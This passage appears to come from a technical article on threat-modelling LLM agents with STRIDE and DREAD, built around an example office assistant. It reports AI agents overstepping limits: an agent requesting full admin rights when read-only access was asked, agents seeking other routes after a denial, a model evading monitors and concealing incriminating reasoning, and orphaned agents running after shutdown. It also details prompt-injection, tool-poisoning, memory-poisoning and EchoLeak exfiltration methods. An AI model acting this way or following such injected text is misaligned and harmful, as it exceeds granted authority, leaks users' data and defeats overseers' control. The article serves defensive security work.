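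Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can make many attempts, and even a low success rate per attempt can add up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.21%, a hundred attempts would give about a 19% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula usually overestimates the chance for an attacker who doesn't learn from failures, because some tasks resist every attempt. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would predict almost certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

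Scores of zero need the same care. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, yet VentureBeat reports a 7.03% success rate for single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding test. The most likely explanation is a harder test, since the second attacker adapted its attacks to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, an impressive result that may not hold against the next generation of attackers. Even if it does, teams that use older or cheaper models face higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a broad range of models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4, and found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when judged by a language model and 15.4% when judged by fixed rules.

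A team therefore needs a control that works after an injection has succeeded. For outgoing mail, the orchestrator can compare each recipient with the addresses in the user's request and block the message if any recipient isn't among them. This works when the user types an address, but gives less protection when the user writes "reply to whoever asked about the invoice", because the correct address then has to come from an email.

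### Poisoned tools

Tool poisoning uses the same weakness but puts the text in a tool's description, which stays in the context for every request. The attacker doesn't need the model to use the poisoned tool.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They took 353 legitimate tools from 45 live MCP servers and wrote descriptions for additional, malicious tools. Each test placed one malicious description in the agent's instructions alongside the server's legitimate tools, then gave the agent a harmless request. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although Huang and colleagues put the number at 1,312.

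The test cases follow three patterns:

- The malicious tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time. When the user asks for the time, the description directs the agent to read a private file first.
- The tool poses as a background security check. Its description makes reading the private file a condition of any file operation, so the user triggers the attack without asking for the tool.
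- The description contains a general rule that changes the details of other tools' calls, for example by replacing the recipient of every email.

The last pattern worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for the imitation and 26.7% for the false security check. In the office assistant, the user would ask to send meeting notes to a colleague, and the model would call the genuine mail tool with the attacker's address. Restricting the malicious tool's permissions would not prevent this, because the orchestrator never runs that tool.

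Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest success rate, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks failed because the agent ignored the description, but in 18.9% of the failures the agent called the malicious tool itself, which could be just as harmful outside a test.

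Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their figures support this for reasoning but only weakly for size. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the larger Qwen3 models showed the same effect. But the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, with or without reasoning. The newer models' results on other injection tests also count against a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable.

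All the models in *MCPTox* date from 2025 or earlier, so 72.8% is a poor estimate for an agent built today. But the low rates for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra can't replace it. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero. They suggest that, to succeed, an attack in a description has to state when the action applies and give a plausible reason for it. A model that resists injected emails could therefore still be weak against a well-written description.

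Wang and colleagues propose scanning descriptions for suspicious commands when the agent connects to a server. Legitimate descriptions also contain commands, such as an instruction to look up a customer number before changing an order, so a scanner can't identify the malicious ones with certainty. Checking the resulting tool call against the user's request is more reliable for this attack, because the user named the recipient in the meeting-notes example.

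A tool that was harmless when someone approved it may also change later, which Huang and colleagues call a rug pull. The orchestrator can guard against this by storing a hash of each approved definition. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. If the hash no longer matches, the orchestrator should withhold the tool until someone reviews it again. The hash has to cover the whole definition, including the names and descriptions of the tool's parameters, since Huang and colleagues list attacks through those too. It can't reveal a change in the server's code if the definition stays the same, so a mail tool might start copying every message to a third party and still pass the check.

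### Poisoned memory

An injected email normally affects the conversation in which the assistant reads it, but if the assistant saves a note based on the email, the attack can continue after that conversation ends. Suppose an email on Monday states, as if it were company policy, that invoices should also go to an outside accounting address. The orchestrator saves this as a note along flow 11. On Friday the user asks the assistant to send an invoice, flow 12 brings the note back, and the assistant adds the outside address. By then the email is no longer in the context, and deleting it from the mailbox would not delete the note.

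*From Storage to Steering* needed a short conversation with the agent to plant such an instruction, but an agent can also pick one up by reading a web page. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which an agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions on it, and later recalled them on other websites. The attack bypassed the permission checks on those sites.

Memory systems can do similar damage without an attacker. When they merge and shorten old notes, they may keep a claim but drop the information about who made it or how far to trust it. Shah and Kathrotia report that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. An agent could later treat an opinion from a stranger's email as an established fact. Summaries of long conversations also lose limits that users have set, keeping an average of only 17% of them in one set of tests. Kohnfelder and Garg counted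 accidents as threats, so an assistant that loses the instruction "never mail the client without asking me" belongs in the threat model.

The remedy is to store each note's source and trust level with it and keep both through every rewrite. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, labelling memories with their authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that had resulted from losing that information. The labels also let an investigator find every note that came from a malicious email. However, if a summary of twenty messages takes the label of the least trusted one, a single outside message makes the whole summary untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately avoids this but makes the memory more complicated. The labels can also be wrong, because a model often assigns them after reading the untrusted text itself.

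### Repudiation

In ordinary software, repudiation usually involves someone who acted and then denies it. With an agent, the person denying it may be telling the truth. If the office assistant sends a confidential price list to a competitor, the mail server's record shows that the message came from the user's account at 14:02. That record is the same whether the user requested the message, the model confused two contacts, or an email contained an instruction to send it. A user who did request it can therefore blame the assistant, and the supplier of a faulty assistant can blame the user.

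Threat models give repudiation surprisingly little attention. Huang and colleagues identified 57 threats to MCP systems and classified only one, insufficient logging on the server, as repudiation.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use a similar case, in which an agent emails customer information it should not have disclosed. They point out that a log with many entries may still be useless. If the rule is that no mail may leave the company without the user's approval, an investigator can conclude that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't allow a decision. If the log never records approvals, only the third conclusion is possible.

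For the office assistant, the log should hold at least the following:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The initiating user, the session and the agent's own identity | A user's request at 14:00, handled by the office assistant | Whether a person started the task, and which program acted |
| The source of every piece of context | The sender and message number of each email, the origin of each note, and a hash of each tool description | Whose words the model had received |
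| Each tool call with its full arguments and result | The recipient, text and attachments | What the agent did |
| Each approval | Who approved, when, what the screen displayed, and how often the orchestrator has used the approval | Whether the user agreed to this message |
| Blocked attempts and retries | A first draft that a policy check stopped | Whether the final message got round a rule |

With these records, an investigator can trace the competitor's address. If it appears in the user's request, the user probably asked for the message. If it first appears in an email from a stranger, injection is the main suspicion. If the assistant found it in an old message while searching for a contact with a similar name, a mistake by the model is more likely. The investigator has to repeat this for each part of the call, because the parts can come from different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions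 through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight based on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but takes the reservation number from the customer's original request. Similarly, the office assistant's user might have asked it to send the price list, while an injected email might have supplied the address.

An approval needs a limit on how many times it can be used, as well as an expiry date. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash can reuse an approval. The approval must also refer to a particular action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a scheme that binds the user's consent to a standardised description of the operation. Without something similar, a log may show that the user clicked "yes" but not which action they approved.

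Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the additional records help. They ran an agent's surrounding software through 240 multi-step tasks and planted faults in half of them, including injected text with a false source, reused approvals and memory that lost its trust labels. In 16.7% of the faulty runs, a log of tool calls alone was enough to find the step where the fault began. Their full record was enough in 98.3%, but this fell to 48.3% when they removed the links between each piece of text and its source. The 98.3% is a best case because they chose the faults and the fields of the record. The drop to 48.3% is more useful to a team deciding what to leave out of its records.

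Even a full record shows only what the model received. If ten emails were in the context, an investigator can't prove from the log which one led to the call. They can rerun the step without the suspicious email and see whether the model still sends the price list. Models vary from one run to the next, so they need to repeat the test many times, and the result is a probability.

The model's explanation of why it sent the message can suggest where an investigator should look, but the records have to come from the orchestrator. When asked, the model would generate new text, perhaps from a context that still contains the attacker's instructions. Dziemian and colleagues required most successful attacks to leave no trace in the final answer, and they warn that a compromised model may invent a plausible reason for what it did. The reasoning that some models write before acting is somewhat better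 evidence, but its value may be declining. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and in some tests the model evaded monitors when instructed to.

Those records are useful only if nobody has altered them. The orchestrator should write them to a store that none of the agent's tools can reach. It can also include in each entry a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues rate this above a log that only forbids deletion, and rate digital signatures higher still because an outsider can verify them. In a test they report, checking each tool call and writing a signed, hash-linked record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. The tested system recorded which program made each call but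 only part of the chain of people and agents behind it.

The log also takes little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a thousand steps. Including the full text of emails and tool calls takes more space and creates a privacy problem, since the log becomes a second copy of the user's mail. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping that text in a separate encrypted store and putting only hashes and labels in the log. Their design assumes that the agent's operator is honest. A company that holds both the log and the signing key could rewrite the history of a disputed message, so a customer who doesn't trust the company would need someone else to keep a copy of the hashes.

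## How do information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege arise in an agent?

The element chart gives the office assistant 21 prompts for information disclosure, 21 for denial of service and only three for elevation of privilege, one per process. Those counts mostly reflect how many flows the diagram has, so a team shouldn't use them to set priorities. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, orders risks differently in its list of the ten most serious for LLM applications. According to SC Media, prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure is second, excessive agency (an agent with more power than its job needs) is third, and unbounded consumption is sixth. Prompt injection is also the usual first step in the attacks described here.

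### Information disclosure

In ordinary software, a leak usually means a program gave data to someone it should have refused. The office assistant can leak a contract even when every permission check works, because the user is allowed to both read and forward it.

An assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending mail. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats, and researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it that they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with a single email from outside the employee's company. The attacker worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't flag them. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work topic, the search put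 the email in the context window beside internal documents.

The model then followed the instructions in the email. It put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image. The page could load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so loading the image sent the secret out as part of the address. The employee didn't need to click on anything, and the answer didn't mention the email.

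*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline from public sources. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both made the flaw public on 11 June. Nobody is known to have used the attack against a customer. The official record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces as CVE-2025-32711, lists exploitation as "none". It also gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of ten from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it adds a small effect on integrity and marks the flaw's "scope" as changed, meaning that a weakness in one component affected resources under another's authority. The two scores therefore differ partly over whether the attack crossed a trust boundary.

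In the office assistant, the same attack would enter as incoming mail (flow 9), reach the model through flows 8, 6 and 3, and leave in the answer through flows 4 and 2. The diagram omits the last step, from the user's screen to a stranger's web server, and a team that guarded only the mail tool would overlook it. The simplest control is a chat window that loads model-written images and links only if their addresses are on a short list. The team also has to check whether any listed address forwards requests elsewhere. Willison (2025) had already seen similar leaks through links in a dozen products, and traces them to the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

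Controls on the user's computer don't stop a leak if the request carrying the data is sent from somewhere else. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and open a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so monitoring at the user's company might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no public evidence of victims.

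Reddy and Gujral propose stopping the attack earlier by having the assistant answer from internal sources unless the user asks for external ones. If an outsider's email never enters the context for a question about an internal project, EchoLeak fails whatever the email contains. They did not test this or their other proposals. The restriction would also make an office assistant less useful, because answering a question like "What did the client think of our price?" requires both the client's email and the internal price list.

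If both have to be in the context, limits on where the assistant can send data are only a partial defence. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to an outsider. Such a monitor can't distinguish a message that gives the client a meeting time from one that reveals the company's lowest acceptable price. The orchestrator therefore also has to examine the text, but a filter for known secrets may miss one that the model has reworded.

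### Leaks from one user to another

A shared memory can leak information without an attacker. Suppose a whole department uses one office assistant. A manager asks it to help plan redundancies, and the orchestrator saves a note about the plan (flow 11). A week later someone else asks what the department is working on, and the note comes back through flow 12. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example in which a laboratory agent learns one scientist's methods and later reveals an unpublished line of research to a colleague. The agent saves whatever improves its work and has no way to separate what it may share from what it may not.

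*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured such leaks in one memory system. The system returned material outside the agent's scope in 43.9% of the 164 searches that should have returned nothing. It also failed to return permitted material in 14.3% of 28 searches. The leaks occurred between agents that belonged to the same customer, so a team could choose a product that separates its customers properly and still have this problem among its own staff.

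Conventional access control works well here. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures blocked the leak: a separate store for each user, a search that filters by owner, or an ownership check on each result before it enters the context. The office assistant could keep notes private unless users choose to share them. That would make it less useful as a department's common memory, which may have been the reason for a shared store.

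To save computation, a model provider may cache intermediate results and reuse them when requests from different users begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' queries through such a cache. A team that runs its own model can turn off sharing between users, but a team that buys access has to ask the provider.

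### Denial of service

Denial of service often means flooding a server until it can't answer. An agent can also stop working because it has spent its budget or reached its rate limit, the number of requests or tokens a provider allows per minute. If the mailbox keeps returning an error, the model may keep repeating the same search, and everyone else who shares the account has to wait. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, and warns that a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The list contains only overruns, so it doesn't show how common they are.

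Long tasks cost more than their number of steps suggests, because the orchestrator resends the whole context at each step. In a task of *N* steps, the first tool result goes to the model *N* − 1 times, the second *N* − 2 times, and so on. If the context starts with *P* tokens and each step adds *T*, then Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input as:

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

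Suppose the office assistant starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and user request, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens. These round, illustrative figures leave out the model's output, discounts for repeated text, and any shortening of the history.

| Steps | Tokens sent in the last step | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
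| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.42 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | $1.44 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2,700,000 | $8.10 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | $31.20 |

Running ten times as many steps costs 74 times as much. A stranger can also raise the cost by sending a long email. If the email adds 20,000 tokens in the first step of a 20-step task, the orchestrator resends them 19 times. Those 380,000 extra tokens raise the cost from $1.44 to $2.58.

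A budget of $2 per task would stop the 100-step task after 23 steps, at $1.86, if the orchestrator estimates the cost of each call before making it. If it checks only afterwards, the 24th step takes the total to $2.02. But a script that restarts the task after every failure could run it 500 times overnight and spend about $930 without exceeding the cap on any run. The team therefore needs a second limit, per user or per day. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose something similar for error recovery, where all attempts draw on one shared allowance that a restart can't reset.

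Zhang and colleagues tested malicious tools that returned padded results and hints that another call would help. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while harmless sessions cost at most $0.025, and 51 of the 69 priced attack sessions cost more than $0.10. They also report a session whose total input was 14,293 times its first input. This ratio is less alarming given that the sessions began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, and the harmless 100-step task in the table has a ratio of 2,080. Most of the models tested were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

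A user may not notice from an agent's answer that an attack has made the query more expensive. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) used an automated search to turn harmless tool servers into wasteful ones, and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task. Those tests ran in an emulator with prepared tool results, so costs in a real product could differ.

Budgets also interrupt legitimate work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent with a fixed cap of $0.10 finished only 13 of 24 long tasks. It finished 22 when the orchestrator released more money each time it verified progress. Verifying progress is feasible for a task like filing 40 invoices, but harder when the user asks the office assistant to find out why a client is unhappy.

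Shortening the history also saves money, if it keeps the facts that later steps need. On tasks that depended on earlier tool results, only 2 of 12 succeeded with each of two providers when those results were deleted. When ordinary code replaced the results with short lists of facts, 10 tasks succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other. On other tasks, keeping the full results cost between 21% and 36% more than deleting or compressing them.

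### Elevation of privilege

Someone can gain an agent's powers without breaking into any of its software. The basic pattern is the confused deputy, which Hardy described in a 1988 paper and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. By naming the billing file, a user who had no permission to change it could make the compiler overwrite it.

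An employee can exploit an agent in the same way with an ordinary question. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query and displays the result. If the orchestrator had sent the query with the user's own credentials, the database would have rejected it.

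The user's own credentials give less protection against an injected email, whose author may need only the rights that the user already has. The attack can reach further if the agent passes work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces one case:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message from an outsider.
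3. The message contains a request for a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that this task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The bank or accounting service can confirm which program called it, but not that an email caused the call.

The user's restriction was lost at step 4, so the finance agent acted with its full normal authority, and neither agent needed a new permission. One remedy is to pass on a credential that can only become narrower with each handover. The finance agent would then have received permission only to read invoices. *DelegateGuard* analysed this approach formally and tested it against an attacker who adapted to it. Narrowing authority stopped agents from gaining extra powers or reusing permissions that the user had withdrawn, but it did not stop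 leaks through permitted destinations. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires that the authority at every handover be traceable to a person who granted it.

Withdrawing authority is harder if some agents are still running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that continue after someone has shut down the one that started them. Checking permissions only at the start of a long task is not enough, because a withdrawal has to interrupt work already under way. An orphaned agent may also keep spending money, so the budget should cover every agent a task creates.

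Splitting permissions between agents does not always contain an attack. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier problem with phone apps, in which one app can read a password, another can access the internet, and neither can do both, but together they can leak the password. An office assistant that reads mail and a research agent that browses the web could leak emails in the same way if they share information.

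Many agents also start with more authority than they need. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that broad or long-lived permissions turn a small deviation in the model's instructions into a serious action. Suppose the office assistant's mail token lets it create forwarding rules, although no feature uses them. One injected instruction could then create a rule that sends a copy of every future message to an outsider, long after the original email has left the context. A token limited to searching and sending mail would prevent this.

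The model may also request excessive authority when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within the workspace they had permission to use. The same work notes that agents will look for another route after a user denies a request, so a refusal blocks only that action unless the permissions rule out the alternatives.

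### Which controls still work when the model is fooled?

Scoped credentials and sandboxes apply regardless of what text the model produces. Human approval also works outside the model, but it depends on the reviewer's attention. Filters and written instructions rely on a model recognising an attack.

| Control | What enforces it | What it can stop in the office assistant | What can still get through |
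|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to one user and task | The mail server or database | Reading a colleague's mailbox | Misuse of mail that the user may read and send |
| Sandbox | The operating system and network | Connections to unapproved servers | Leaks through approved servers, as in EchoLeak |
| Approval of consequential actions | The user | A contract sent to a stranger | Anything the user approves without reading |
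| Filter or reviewing model | A classifier or second model | Many known kinds of attack | New or unusual wording |
| Instructions in the prompt | The model itself | Some injections and careless mistakes | Text that persuades the model to ignore them |

The case for credentials and sandboxes rests mainly on how they work. If the mail server refuses a token, no wording in an email can make it accept the token. But someone has to keep them correctly configured. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience rather than security, since a sandbox with badly chosen limits would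 cut prompts just as much.

Approval has a much weaker record when users face many prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of requests to run individual actions. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

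*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from real users about agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision, for example by showing a routine command that ran a script but not the script's contents. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent.

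Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, sends each action to a classifier instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find weaknesses in the classifier, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

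When an agent resists injected instructions in a test, it is hard to tell how much its filter contributed. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without the additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the filter had almost nothing left to stop. The effect is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attackers had tuned their texts against an older Claude model, not against either company's filter. The EchoLeak email, however, was written to get past Microsoft's classifier and did so.

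Ambiguous requests cause problems even without an injection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which deliberately vague requests caused automated permission systems to miss some actions that went beyond what the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to "tidy up the project folder", it is unclear whether that includes deleting old drafts, so a model reviewing the agent's actions may misjudge a deletion. If the agent's credential can't delete files, the drafts are safe whatever the reviewing model decides.

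For the office assistant, a sensible order is to limit the credentials first, then restrict network access, then add a filter to catch some of the remaining misuse. The orchestrator can reserve approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an attachment to a new outside address. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, though some of those plan rejections surely concern quality rather than safety. A plan also protects the user only if the orchestrator makes the agent follow it, since an email the assistant reads later may contain instructions that nobody had seen when the user approved the plan.

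## What did a full STRIDE analysis of agent software find?

In a study published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues applied STRIDE to MCP as a whole rather than to one product such as the office assistant. Their diagram has five components: the host and client (the application a person uses and the part of it that manages server connections), the language model, the MCP server, the files, databases, APIs and tools behind that server, and an authorisation server that issues access tokens. They list 57 threats and assign each to one STRIDE category.

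| Component | S | T | R | I | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host and client | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Language model | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| MCP server | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Files, databases, APIs and tools | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Authorisation server | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 22 | 1 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 57 |

Tampering and information disclosure make up two-thirds of the listed threats. More surprisingly, seven of the 24 combinations of process and STRIDE category have no threat listed. STRIDE-per-element considers all six categories for each process, and every component here except the files and tools is a process. For example, the list has no denial-of-service threat for the authorisation server, although agents could not get new tokens if it stopped working. A team going through the element chart would have had to consider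 that threat.

### Where the 57 threats came from

The gaps exist because Huang and colleagues mostly used STRIDE to sort threats that other people had already found, whereas STRIDE-per-element is a way to find threats. By name, 20 of the 57 threats match an earlier analysis of MCP, 22 match a ranking by the security company Adversa AI, ten are OWASP's risks for LLM applications, and five match a 2013 threat model for OAuth.

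The earlier analysis appears in Narajala and Habler's *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Huang and colleagues describe it as a STRIDE model, but it mentions STRIDE only as an inspiration. It sorts threats by the seven layers of MAESTRO, a newer framework for AI systems, and by the part of MCP they affect. It lists 21 threats, without STRIDE labels or numerical scores. All of them appear by name in the later list except manipulation through prompts, which is listed there as OWASP's prompt injection.

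Narajala and Habler give far more space to defences than to threats. Against tool poisoning, for instance, they propose comparing the permissions a tool requests with its description, which would expose a calculator that requests file access. They also suggest running a new tool in a sandbox for its first real requests and monitoring what it tries to access. They admit that the full set of controls requires considerable expertise and perhaps new tools, so a small team would have to choose among them.

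The study's only repudiation threat, insufficient logging on the server, also comes from Narajala and Habler. None of the entries taken from the other three lists received that label. The scarcity therefore says more about the lists than about MCP, and the rule of one label per threat made it worse. At least three of the other 56 threats would also leave an investigator unable to establish who did what:

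- In the confused deputy case that Adversa AI's *MCP Security* (2025) describes, a server holding several users' tokens carries out one user's request with another user's token. The records of the service behind it would then name the wrong person. The study labels this elevation of privilege.
- A server that passes a user's token straight on to another service can make its own actions look like the user's. The study labels this tampering.
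- A server that accepts requests without authentication has no identity to record. The study labels this information disclosure.

The study's threat list has no repudiation threat for the client, even though its own tests found gaps in client logging. Of the seven MCP clients examined, only Cline kept a complete log of tool calls that users could read. Claude Desktop and Continue kept partial logs, Cursor and Langflow kept none that users could read, and the authors could not determine what Gemini CLI and Claude Code recorded.

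### Do the labels matter?

Some of the labels are hard to defend. The study labels "tool name spoofing" (the use of look-alike names) as tampering and separates it from tool shadowing, whereas Adversa AI groups both under missing integrity checks. The study also labels "overreliance", where people trust a wrong answer, as tampering, although nobody has altered anything.

Remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own programs on someone else's machine, is a more serious case. Huang and colleagues call it tampering, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg listed running untrusted data as code among the causes of elevation of privilege. Both labels fit, but a team thinking about tampering might check signatures on the server's files, while one thinking about elevation of privilege would run the server with as few permissions as possible, so that an intruder's code could do little. A server needs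 both defences, and a team that looks them up by category could miss one.

The study recommends checking a tool when it registers, checking why the model selected it, restricting it while it runs, and reviewing the logs afterwards. These steps follow the stages of a tool call, so the STRIDE labels make little difference to them. David LeBlanc of Microsoft, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?*, conceded in 2007 that STRIDE "isn't a rigorous classification" but thought it useful for focusing a debate about what to do. That seems right for a single threat, but STRIDE is a poor basis for counting threats. The study's 22 tampering threats, for example, include basic, "advanced" and "full schema" versions of tool poisoning.

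### Scoring with DREAD

STRIDE doesn't rank threats, so Huang and colleagues added DREAD. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling* treats the two as complementary because STRIDE describes how a threat causes damage and DREAD focuses on the consequences. The scorer rates each threat up to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds the ratings. Huang and colleagues classed a total of 40 or more as critical, 25 to 39 as high, 11 to 24 as medium, and 10 or less as low.

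Of the 57 threats, eight were rated critical, 33 high, 13 medium and three low. With 41 threats in the top two bands, the bands are of limited help to a team that can fix only ten, and the individual scores are even harder to rely on.

| Threat | Damage | Repro-ducibility | Exploit-ability | Affected users | Discover-ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 |
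| Vulnerable communication (server) | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 39.5 |
| Insecure communication (client) | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Theft of client credentials | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 38.5 |
| Tool name spoofing | 8 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 36 |
| Tool shadowing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Insufficient auditability | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Configuration file exposure | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

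The two communication threats are the same problem at opposite ends of a connection: someone intercepts or alters traffic between client and server. At the server's end, the authors scored it 39.5, which falls between two severity bands, and rounded up to critical. At the client's end, they scored it 30, almost ten points lower, because they thought an attacker there would need advanced skills.

The oddest result is the low rating for configuration file exposure, the threat that someone leaves a file that can contain API keys and access tokens on a public website or in a public code repository. The study rates it as causing no damage and affecting no users, and says that exploiting it takes advanced programming and networking skills. Adversa AI, whose ratings were supposed to guide the scores, also ranks the threat low, but gives it an impact of five out of ten and calls it trivial to exploit,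 since an attacker can find the files with a web search. Suppose a second scorer chose 5 for damage (information disclosure), 10 for exploitability (a browser is enough), 2.5 for affected users (one person) and 8 for discoverability (publicly known). With reproducibility unchanged, the total would be 33, and the threat would move from low to high. The study rates credential theft at 38.5, and its first client test involves stealing this kind of configuration file.

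The scale is part of the problem. It assigns 5 points of damage to "information disclosure" but 8 to the compromise of individuals' *non-sensitive* data, so a scorer could reasonably give only 5 if the office assistant leaked a confidential contract. Adding the ratings is also a problem, because an attack that destroys the system for every user scores only 22.5, a medium, if it is hard to reproduce, exploit and discover.

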